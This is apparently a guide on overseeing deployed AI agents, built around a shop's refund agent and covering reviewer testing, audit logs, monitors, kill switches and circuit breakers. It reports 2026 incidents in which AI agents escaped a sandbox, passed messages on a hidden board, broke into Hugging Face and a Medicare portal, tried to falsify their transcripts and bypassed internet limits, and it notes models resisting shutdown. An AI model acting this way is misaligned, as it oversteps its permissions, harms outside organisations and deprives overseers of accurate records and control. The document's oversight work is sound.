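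Green's argument is convincing when human approval is the main reason to think an agent is safe enough to deploy. It matters less when other controls would limit the damage even if the reviewers approved everything. For example, the shop's $5,000 hourly limit would still hold if its clerks never refused a refund. Before launch, a deployer could ask whether it would run the agent with reviewers who always said yes. If it wouldn't, it needs good evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes.

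### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to get this evidence is to plant known errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The payment system must never pay a planted request, even if a clerk approves it.

Planted errors should resemble mistakes the agent could plausibly make. The shop might plant a second refund for the same coat, or a claim with a photo of a different product. A $9,000 refund on a $250 coat would be a poor test because the payment system would reject it.

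The shop would need to plant a fair number of them. If it planted one a day for 30 days and the clerks caught 24, the measured catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%. That is precise enough to distinguish good reviewing from very bad reviewing, but not to show whether a new screen layout had raised the rate from 75% to 80%.

Planting errors probably also makes reviewers more alert. The 50 large refunds contain a real mistake once every ten days, so one planted error a day would make mistakes eleven times as common. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests the extra alertness can fade quickly. The shop should keep planting errors at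 irregular intervals, because one month's results might not hold after the tests stop.

Refusal rates and time per decision are easier to track. IMDA says a low refusal rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate bias or fatigue. At the shop, real mistakes are so rare that a week without refusals would not be evidence of rubber-stamping. Time per decision is more useful. If a clerk approved all 50 in four minutes, or about five seconds each, nobody could believe the clerk had read them.

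Time spent on a task seems to be related to results. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though part of the difference could be the time it took to make the fix. Minutes would also be a poor target, since a clerk can leave a request open while doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of tracking is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance.

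Reviewers also need the information and authority to refuse. A clerk who sees only an amount and the agent's summary can't tell whether the coat was torn. The screen should show the order, the customer's message and photos, the delivery record and earlier refunds. When a clerk misses a planted error, the shop should first check whether the screen showed the facts needed to catch it.

The reviewer's expertise also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginner programmers fixed 17% of hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. X0PA, the recruitment software company, trains its users to recognise cases its agents handle badly, such as applicants with unconventional careers. The shop's clerks would need to know the returns policy well and to have seen examples of refunds the agent got wrong.

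A clerk's authority to refuse a refund depends partly on how the shop treats a clerk who does. If the shop sets a target for refunds per hour, or holds a customer's anger against the clerk who refused, approving is easier. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval.

If clerks still miss most of the planted errors, the shop should stop counting their approval as a control when it estimates residual risk. It could set the payment system to block very large refunds, or send the clerks fewer requests and test them again.

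## Keeping logs and monitoring agents as they run

No clerk sees the shop's 950 smaller refunds before the agent pays them, so the shop has to find the wrong ones by checking the audit log or watching the agent as it works.

### What an audit log must hold

A log is good enough if someone who wasn't there can use it to work out why the agent issued a refund. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions, actions, and any changes to an agent's identity or permissions. The table shows what the shop might record when its agent refunds $180 for a torn coat.

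| Item | Entry for this refund | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The refund agent's own key | To know which agent acted |
| Instruction | The current version of its written instructions | To know what the shop had told it to do |
| Inputs | The customer's message and photo, the order, the delivery record | To know what the agent had to go on |
| Model version | The exact model and settings | To see whether an update changed its behaviour |
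| Tool calls | The request for $180 and the payment system's reply | To see what it tried, including refused requests |
| Approval | None needed below $200; otherwise the clerk's name and decision | To know who accepted the risk |
| Result | The payment reference and time | To confirm that the money moved |

Logging an agent's inputs matters because a harmful action can look normal by itself. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection. Similarly, the shop's log would show an ordinary $180 refund whether the coat was torn or the customer had planted instructions in the message, and someone would have to read the message to tell the difference.

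The shop can't fill in missing entries by running the agent again, because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Language models have some randomness, and the other information the agent sees changes. Logging the model version is useful because an update can also change what the agent does. If wrong refunds jumped from 2 a day to 10, the log would show whether the supplier had updated the model that morning.

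When several agents share a job, their records have to be linked. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the details and a third pays, separate logs may not show which agent made a mistake. The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents. The shop could give each customer request a case number that every agent records.

Storing all this takes little space. If each refund produced 20 kilobytes of text, a year of them would take about 7 gigabytes. But reading it is hard, because agents' logs tend to be long, repetitive and loosely structured. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* mentions tasks that took from a handful of steps to thousands.

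### Two incidents and how long they took to trace

Even a complete log can't prevent harm unless someone reads it and acts on it. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how long that can take.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in a sandbox and with the usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

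OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

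On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, another alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on them.

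OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after a monitoring tool flagged agents on 19 July for attacking OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had announced a break-in three days earlier, but OpenAI had not connected it to its agents. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its break-in, so the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. This account of the response comes from OpenAI, and METR did not examine how the company ran its investigation.

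The other incident took much longer to discover. An OpenAI research agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June Australian time. It retrieved public and non-public data, including parts of internal program files. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

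Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The table compares the delays, using Australian dates for Medicare.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 19 June |
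| OpenAI knows its agents were involved | 20 July, 9 days later | By 12 August, up to 54 days later |
| OpenAI tells the organisation affected | 20 July, the same day | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| Someone there sees the message | 20 July | 11 September, almost 36 hours later |

The delays had different causes. Software detected the agents' behaviour two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but people misjudged it, so a more sensitive monitor might have changed little. In the Medicare case, there was a long delay in finding the breach, then another in telling anyone.

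OpenAI's email then went to an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and the email did not go to its round-the-clock security centre. The prime minister's office and the national cyber-security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email. The government's own systems had also failed to detect it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why.

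Both incidents involved research agents with reduced safeguards, and two cases can't establish a typical delay for business agents. The figures also leave out undiscovered incidents. But they suggest timing three steps separately: from the action to the alert, from the alert to a correct understanding of it, and from that understanding to telling the people affected.

### Protecting the log and deciding how long to keep it

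The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to their own logs and holding any request to delete log entries until a person approves it. The approval rule should cover staff too, since the manager who owns the refund agent might want to hide some mistakes. The shop can correct an error in the log by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place.

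METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed an automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, falsifying only small parts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors used a different copy of the record from the one METR read.

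The most trustworthy entry therefore comes from the system that carries out the action, not from the agent or the computer it runs on. At the shop, the payment system should write the log, and the shop's card processor will have a second record. The shop could easily compare the two every night. If a payment appears in the processor's record but not in the shop's log, money was paid out without going through the policy check.

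The agencies do not say how long to keep logs. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. It is more useful to base the retention period on how long a problem could go unnoticed. OpenAI may have needed up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days might never have found it.

The shop might discover some errors only when it closes its annual accounts, which is a reason to keep the basic entries for over a year. Customers' messages and photos are harder to justify keeping because they are personal data that a thief could steal. The shop could delete those after six months and keep the amounts, model versions and decisions. It would then know that an old refund was wrong but perhaps not why.

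### What "enhanced" and "continuous" could mean

ARC calls for enhanced monitoring in the medium tier and continuous monitoring in the high tier, but does not define the difference. One practical way to tell them apart is by how soon a person learns of a problem. The table applies this to the three versions of the shop's agent.

| Tier | The agent's job | What gets checked | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
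| Low: basic logs | Answers staff questions about returns | A person reads a sample each month | The agent's owner, in office hours |
| Medium: enhanced | Drafts refunds for clerks | Software checks the whole log every night | A supervisor, the next morning |
| High: continuous | Issues refunds | Software checks each request and the running totals | Someone on duty at any hour |

If every refund went wrong, the shop could lose a full day's $40,000 before a nightly check raised an alert, but only about $1,667 with an hourly check.

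These figures assume that someone responds to the alert. If the fault began at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, the shop could lose about $107,000 in refunds over those 64 hours, even though its software had detected the problem within minutes. Continuous monitoring therefore needs either people on duty or an automatic halt. OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

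Coverage matters as well as speed. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they focused on internal coding work, not research like these evaluations. A deployer should check that every agent in its register is connected to a monitor.

### Fixed alerts and baselines

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule. The shop could send an alert at 80 refunds an hour, before the agent reaches its limit of 100. It should also send one whenever the payment system refuses a request. A refund to a different card won't go through, but the attempt may mean a customer has manipulated the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise reviewing such cases first.

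A tripwire is a decoy that no legitimate process should touch. OpenAI is adding them to its research systems. The shop could create an order that no customer placed and raise an alert if the agent tries to refund it. False alerts would be rare, because an agent working properly would have no reason to open that order.

Fixed rules catch only problems that someone anticipated. Anomaly detection instead compares the agent's activity with a baseline of normal behaviour. The refund agent averages 42 refunds an hour, and if requests arrived at random, most hours would have between 29 and 55. An hour with 70 would stand out even though it breaks no rule. That many might be normal in the week after Christmas, so the baseline should use comparable hours and seasons.

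Whether a baseline helps the shop spot a problem also depends on what the shop measures. If the agent started refunding $60 for items that cost $40, the number of refunds would stay the same, and the shop would see the problem only in the average amount. The agencies warn that someone who takes over a trusted agent's identity may avoid detection for a while by staying close to the agent's usual behaviour.

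### A second model that reads actions and reasoning

A second AI model might be able to judge whether a photo shows a torn coat, which no rule can do. It can also check a whole sequence of steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a customer-service agent that opens a support ticket containing planted instructions and then discloses account data. Opening tickets and answering questions about accounts are both part of the agent's job, so a monitor that checks one step at a time would miss the problem.

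Sometimes the sequence involves two agents. In another of the paper's examples, a bank keeps its advisers and traders apart so that traders can't use confidential information about deals. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help. Neither action breaks a rule by itself, so a monitor needs both agents' records to spot the breach.

A second model can also read the agent's chain of thought, the text many models write while working out what to do. This may give a warning before the agent acts, and it can explain puzzling actions. At OpenAI, agents passed messages by creating folders with long names in Artifactory, which would have looked strange in an action log but not obviously dangerous. Their reasoning was much clearer: one agent wrote "There is a shared message board" on finding it, and METR reports that agents joined the attack despite recognising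 that it was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI is extending this kind of monitoring and aims to cover all work in which its models have tools. It says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also gave some of the transcripts to a model that reviews tool calls, and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

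These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tested both monitors on an attack it already understood and gives no false-alert rate for either. An alert would not necessarily have stopped the attack, since staff had let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode are better evidence because they measured detection rates, which were 89% for planted dangerous commands and 83% for real actions that went beyond the user's request.

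No monitor catches everything, and an agent's written reasoning may be incomplete or fail to match what it does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, which requires records of both. But suppliers often give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so a deployer that plans to monitor reasoning should check what it will receive before choosing a model.

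Reading logs with AI also costs money and introduces errors. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". It used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on the investigation, including its experiments. Refund records are far shorter, so the shop's costs would be much lower.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose the shop's monitor catches 90% of wrong refunds and mistakenly flags 2% of correct ones. On a normal day, with 2 wrong refunds and 998 correct ones, it would produce

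0.90 × 2 = 1.8 true alerts and 0.02 × 998 ≈ 20 false ones.

Only 1.8 of about 22 alerts, or 8%, are real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but correct refunds are so much more common than incorrect ones that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alerts.

The monitor is still very useful. A clerk could check 22 alerts a day, at one minute each, for about $7. If the clerk recognised every real alert in time to stop the payment, the shop would save $72. Approving all 1,000 refunds by hand would save $80 but cost $333.

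The clerk's attention will probably limit how many false alerts the shop can tolerate before money does. A minute of the clerk's time costs about 33 cents and a wrong refund costs $40, so checking is financially worthwhile as long as there are fewer than about 120 alerts for each real one. But a clerk who finds that eleven out of twelve alerts are false may start dismissing them all. False alerts also delay customers. If the payment system holds each flagged refund until a clerk decides, about 20 honest people a day have to wait.

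To make the alerts more trustworthy, the shop should concentrate on reducing false ones. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would increase the share of alerts that are real only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-alert rate from 2% to 0.5% would increase it to 26%. But cutting false alerts usually means requiring stronger evidence before flagging a refund, which lets more wrong refunds through. If the catch rate fell to 60% as a result, the shop would miss 0.8 wrong refunds a day instead of 0.2.

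The daily number of alerts can also show that the agent has become less reliable. If it began making 20 mistakes a day, the monitor would flag about 18 of them along with 20 correct refunds. The total would rise from 22 to 38, more than chance would normally explain, and nearly half the alerts would point to real mistakes. A supervisor could notice the increase on the first day, before anyone knew the cause.

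A deployer with 100 agents like this one would get about 2,200 alerts a day, which would take 36 hours to read. Deployers therefore have a practical reason to reserve continuous monitoring for the high tier, and to keep that tier small enough that people can answer its alerts.

### Checking the monitor

The 90% and 2% are invented, so the shop would have to measure the real rates. The false-alert rate is easy to measure, because clerks check every alert anyway.

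Missed errors are much harder to count. The monitor leaves about 978 refunds a day unflagged, and on average only 0.2 of them are wrong. A clerk would have to read about 4,900 of them, chosen at random, to expect to find one mistake. Random samples are still worth reading because they may reveal a kind of error nobody had thought to look for, but they can't show whether the monitor catches 90% of errors or 70%.

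Planted errors work better, as they do for testing clerks. Fatigue doesn't affect software, so the shop could run 100 of them through a test copy of the system at once. If the monitor caught 90, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be roughly 83% to 94%. The result would apply only to the kinds of error planted. The shop should repeat the test whenever the model behind the agent or the monitor changes.

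OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. But testing the software alone would not have exposed the misjudgement of 27 June, so some planted errors should reach the people who answer the alerts, including at least one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

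## Stopping an agent

Once the person on duty decides that an alert is real, they need to stop the agent. "Kill switch" can mean several ways of doing this, and some stop far more than others or leave much more to clean up.

### Five kinds of halt

The table shows the options for the online shop. The speeds are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Halt | Who can trigger it | How fast it acts | What it leaves behind |
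|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | Any clerk, or the payment system | Before the agent's next step | The agent's other conversations, which may have the same fault |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Anyone on duty, or an automatic rule | Seconds, if every system checks them each time | A running agent that can't pay, and customers still waiting for money |
| End the process | Technical staff | Seconds | Half-finished refunds, sub-agents and scheduled jobs |
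| Halt the fleet | A senior manager or the security team | Minutes, if the shop has a complete list of its agents | Everything the agents were doing, and any agent missing from the list |
| Withdraw the model | Management, or the model's supplier | Hours or days | Every agent that used it, now idle or running on a replacement |

For the refund agent, revoking the credentials is usually the best first step. The agent can't pay refunds once the payment system rejects its key, even if it has frozen or is ignoring instructions. Investigators can also still examine the agent while it runs. Withdrawing the model makes sense when the model is at fault, because an agent restarted with the same model would make the same mistakes.

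Revoking an agent's permission fails if another system relies on a saved copy of that permission instead of checking it again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, so that a forgotten copy stops working by itself. They also suggest rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

### What keeps running

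Ending an agent's process can interrupt a refund halfway. If the agent has sent the payment but not yet marked the order as refunded, it may send the payment again after a restart. It may also have promised a refund that it never sent. Before restarting the agent, staff should compare the card processor's record with the shop's orders and the agent's recent messages.

Scheduled jobs are easy to miss. If the agent has scheduled a batch of payments for midnight, another system stores that instruction and will carry it out whether or not the agent is running.

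Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, sometimes without the operator seeing it. A Stanford Law School article objects to Berkeley's shutdown advice because these sub-agents can keep running when their parent stops. The article calls for a kill switch that saves the agent's state and writes a record nobody can alter, so that staff can find and isolate whatever is still running.

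The criticism applies to any switch that ends only one process. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners offer a partial remedy. They would let agents delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted it. They also recommend regularly comparing the register of agents with those actually running. The refund agent doesn't need sub-agents, so the shop can prevent it from creating any.

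### Keeping the switch out of reach

An agent that can change its own settings might undo a halt, perhaps because it treats the halt as an error to fix. In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but researchers disagree about whether this shows a tendency to resist shutdown or only that the models keep working on a task when instructions are unclear. Deployers need safeguards in either case. Stanford Law School argues that an agent can defeat a kill switch without intending to, as long as it has an objective that shutdown would obstruct, and says the Berkeley profile doesn't explain how its shutdown mechanisms would work against such an agent.

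Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, built a toy agent that loops forever and tried several ways to stop it. The simplest combined a cap of 50 steps with a flag that the agent's program checks before every step and the agent cannot change. He suggests keeping the flag in a separate database, a service for switching software features on and off, or an environment variable (a setting that a program receives when it starts). An environment variable is a poor choice because a running program normally uses its own copy, which code inside the program can change but staff outside it can't.

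Hemingway's sample code also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, although his post recommends controls that fail closed, which block the action when something goes wrong. The shop's payment system should refuse every refund if it can't read the flag. A broken database would then delay legitimate refunds, but nobody would discover during an emergency that the switch had stopped working. If the payment system checks the flag, the halt also doesn't depend on the agent's own program reaching the right line of code.

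### What a slow halt costs

Suppose a fault sends the refund agent through last month's orders, and it refunds 20 customers $40 each per minute. The refunds are small and go to different people, so they pass both the $200 limit and the 30-day limit per customer. Suppose also that the shop has not set hourly limits. If staff take 10 minutes to notice, 5 to decide and 1 to halt the agent, the loss is

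20 × $40 × (10 + 5 + 1) = $12,800.

A faster switch would save at most the $800 lost in the final minute. Cutting the time it takes to notice the problem from 10 minutes to 2 would save $6,400. A rule agreed in advance could save most of the $4,000 lost while people decide what to do. For example, the shop could tell staff to stop the agent before investigating whenever it issues more than 60 refunds in 10 minutes.

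### Circuit breakers and false trips

A circuit breaker stops an agent automatically, without anyone having to notice the fault or decide to act. If it halts payments once there have been 100 refunds within 10 minutes, the faulty loop trips it after 5 minutes, at a cost of $4,000. Ordinary business would be very unlikely to trip it, because the normal rate is about 7 refunds in 10 minutes.

The hourly limit of 100 refunds described earlier would stop the loop at the same point, but payments would resume when the hour ended. A loop that began at 5 p.m. on Friday could pay out $4,000 an hour until 9 a.m. on Monday, or $256,000. A circuit breaker keeps payments stopped until a person resets it. The shop should therefore have the breaker trip whenever the agent reaches its hourly limit.

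A threshold of 100 is also much higher than necessary. The table compares three thresholds, assuming that refund requests arrive at random and the breaker counts them in separate 10-minute blocks.

| Refunds in 10 minutes | Loss before the breaker trips | False trips at the normal rate | False trips in a busy week, at 70 refunds an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $800 | About 2 a year | 2 or 3 a day |
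| 30 | $1,200 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 100 | $4,000 | Almost none | Almost none |

On these figures, 30 is clearly better than 100, but real requests come in bunches. If the shop recalled a faulty kettle, 50 people might ask for refunds within 10 minutes. The shop should look up its busiest 10 minutes of the past year before choosing a threshold, and raise the threshold temporarily before a recall.

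A false trip does little harm here, because a half-hour halt delays about 21 refunds and most customers would barely notice. The threshold should be higher for an agent whose work cannot wait, such as one that keeps a computer network running. Even if each false trip does little harm, frequent ones are a problem because staff may start resetting the breaker without checking why it tripped. Someone could also trip it deliberately by sending the shop a large number of claims.

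Circuit breakers based on speed miss slow faults. One wrong refund every two minutes would add only 5 refunds to the usual 7 in 10 minutes, but it would cost $28,800 a day. Hemingway retells another developer's post about four research agents, two of which sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days. Every health check looked normal, and people noticed only when they opened a $47,000 bill. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates why an agent also needs a cap on total spending. If the costs built up evenly, a $5,000 cap would have stopped the loop on the second day.

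### Knight Capital

Financial firms have had to stop runaway software for much longer than deployers of AI agents have. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

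Knight had installed new code on its order router, the system that sends customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted completed trades to determine when to stop, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the rest of the function. When new orders reactivated the function, it kept sending trades, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

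Knight lost time at every stage of the halt:

- **Noticing.** An internal system sent 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw positions building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show that the account had a $2 million limit.
- **Deciding.** The technical team had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while it kept trading.
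- **Halting.** Knight had no procedure for stopping the router when it misbehaved, and the $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could block orders.

Knight already had a control that automatically stopped some of another trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit. It also checked orders before they reached the router, but didn't sufficiently check the orders the router sent out. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) concluded from Knight and similar failures that firms need risk controls at every step of trading. For an AI agent, this supports putting the last check in the payment system, after the agent has made its decisions.

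### What the trading rules require

The US market access rule was already in force when Knight failed. It requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset financial limits, and to review these controls regularly. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, their assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A deployer that audits its agents against a checklist could easily make the same mistake.

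The EU explicitly requires a kill switch for algorithmic trading. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and must know which algorithm and trader sent each one. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says that a single decision must be enough to cancel the orders, though it doesn't have to be carried out with a single button. The regulation also requires a form of circuit breaker that switches the system off after a set number of repeated trades, until a designated employee turns it back on.

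Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had pressed such a switch after 45 minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had bought. Revoking the refund agent's credentials likewise prevents further refunds but doesn't recover money already paid out.

Trading also has kill switches outside the firm. EU rules, reproduced by Better Regulation, require trading venues to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its orders. Markets Media's *Exchanges bank on kill switches to prevent future trading knightmares* reports that two US exchange operators added manual and automatic kill switches after Knight's failure. The shop could ask its card processor for a similar control, such as a daily limit on refunds that the shop's own software cannot raise.

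### Whether the trading rules helped

Most of the evidence is about whether firms follow the rules, not whether the rules reduce losses. In its 2021 review, ESMA found no fundamental problems and judged that the rules had broadly achieved their aims, according to Linklaters' *ESMA report proposes changes to scope of MiFID II algorithmic trading*. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025) reports that ESMA found most investment firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading.

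Other findings are less positive. The UK's financial regulator sampled ten trading firms in 2025. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the regulator found material weaknesses in compliance oversight and testing, although governance had improved since 2018. In 2022, while the EU rules were in force, a flash crash (a sudden, brief fall in share prices) hit Nordic markets. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reports that ESMA responded by examining firms' pre-trade controls and later issued more detailed guidance to national supervisors.

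One crash doesn't show that the rules failed, because they may have prevented others or made this one smaller. But a regulator's favourable review of its own rules is weak evidence that they worked. A better test would compare trading errors before and after the rules, or between firms with stronger and weaker controls, but none of these sources includes such a comparison.

Kill switches could also cause harm. In 2013, *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported concerns that shutting down faulty trading algorithms could backfire. If a large firm suddenly withdraws all its orders, for instance, other traders may have nobody to trade with. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading and to plan how they will manage outstanding orders. An agent that many other systems depend on needs a similar plan.

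### Rollback and fallback

After the 16-minute loop, the shop has 320 wrong refunds to undo. It can use the audit log to find them and cancel those that have not cleared. For the rest, it has to ask customers to return the money, and some will refuse.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the agent can make things worse. While looking for the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, and they began sending unwanted orders, as the eighth already was. The shop should test the old version against its current systems before relying on it. It also makes sense to cut off payments before changing any code.

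The shop still has to serve customers while the agent is off. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest designing systems so that some functions keep working when others fail. If the payment system is at fault, the agent could keep answering questions about orders. If the agent's decisions about refunds are wrong, clerks should take over and work without its suggestions. Requests arrive at about 42 an hour, and a clerk who needs a minute for each can handle 60, so one clerk per shift could keep up for a while.

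### Halting work across an organisation

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted whole categories of work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training to prepare its latest models for release, and *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic stopped external cyber-security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

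OpenAI stopped a training run after the model got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press connects the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites, and says OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident in its additional safeguards.

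These halts mostly affected research, and the companies took days to decide on some of them, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a shop should stop a refund agent. They are more useful as examples of how much to halt and when to resume. Stopping one training run was enough to contain one incident, but a weakness shared by many systems required a wider pause.

It is also safer to end a pause when someone has fixed the problem than on a set date. But a company that judges its own safeguards can still restart too early, as OpenAI did with its cyber evaluations in July. The shop could reduce this risk by having someone outside the refund team confirm the fix.

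### What each tier needs

Every agent that can act needs a manual off switch, but the other arrangements for stopping it can vary by risk tier. The table lists suggestions for three versions of the shop's agent.

| | Low: answers staff questions about returns | Medium: drafts refunds for clerks | High: issues refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual halt | Its owner disables its login | Any clerk can pause it | Anyone on duty can cut off its payments |
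| Automatic halt | A monthly spending cap | Caps on running time and drafts per hour | Circuit breakers on the refund rate and the daily total |
| Fallback | Staff read the policy themselves | Clerks write refunds from scratch | Clerks decide and pay |
| Restart | The owner | A supervisor | A named manager, after someone confirms the fix |
| Drill | Once, before launch | Once a year | Every three months, sometimes at night |

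Many more people should be able to stop a high-tier agent than restart it. A mistaken halt causes the shop half an hour of delays, while a mistaken restart could set off the loop again. The EU trading regulation similarly requires that compliance staff either have direct access to the kill switch or be able at any time to contact someone who does, so they don't have to rely on the trader whose algorithm is causing the trouble.

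### How to run a drill

The shop could run its drill in a test copy of the system, starting a loop of 20 fake refunds a minute without warning the staff on duty. It would record when the first alert arrives, when someone decides to stop the agent, and when the last payment goes through. These times would replace the invented 10, 5 and 1 minutes in the loss calculation. If the whole process took 25 minutes at night, the shop could lose $20,000 without a circuit breaker.

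Once the drill has halted the agent, staff should check whether any scheduled payment still went out, match the payments to the orders, and restart the agent to see whether it pays anyone twice. They should then repeat the loop with the circuit breaker on, to confirm that the breaker trips at the right number and stays tripped.

The EU trading regulation requires annual tests of shutdown and recovery plans. Firms must also test their systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months and periodically check that staff can reach each other outside trading hours. High-volume testing would also be useful for the refund agent, since an agent stuck in a loop could slow down the monitoring just when staff need it. Knight's monitoring screen fell behind during the surge of trades and showed inaccurate figures.

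The shop should also occasionally halt the real agent, because a test copy can differ from the live system, as Knight's eighth server differed from the other seven. A five-minute halt at a quiet time would delay three or four refunds and show whether the switch reaches every server that can send a payment.

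## Third-party validation and reporting to regulators

When a deployer tests its own controls, its staff can miss whatever they never thought to try, and the manager in charge may want the agent to pass. ARC's high tier therefore adds third-party validation and reporting to regulators. But "third-party validation" can mean at least four different services, and a deployer could easily mistake one for another when buying.

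### Four kinds of validation

| Kind | Access the outsider needs | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system | Policies, records and staff interviews | The organisation has a working process for managing AI | Whether any particular agent is safe |
| Audit of controls | Settings, permissions, logs and approval records | The controls existed and operated in the period checked | Whether they are the right controls |
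| Adversarial testing | A working copy of the agent, with its tools | The attacks tried did not work on that version | Attacks nobody tried, and ordinary mistakes |
| Embedded evaluators | Lasting access to a developer's models, records and staff | The evaluators have seen no problem serious enough to report | What they were not shown, and how customers use the model |

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for certification, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks that the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. It doesn't have to test the refund agent itself, so the shop could hold a valid certificate even if its agent paid every claim it received.

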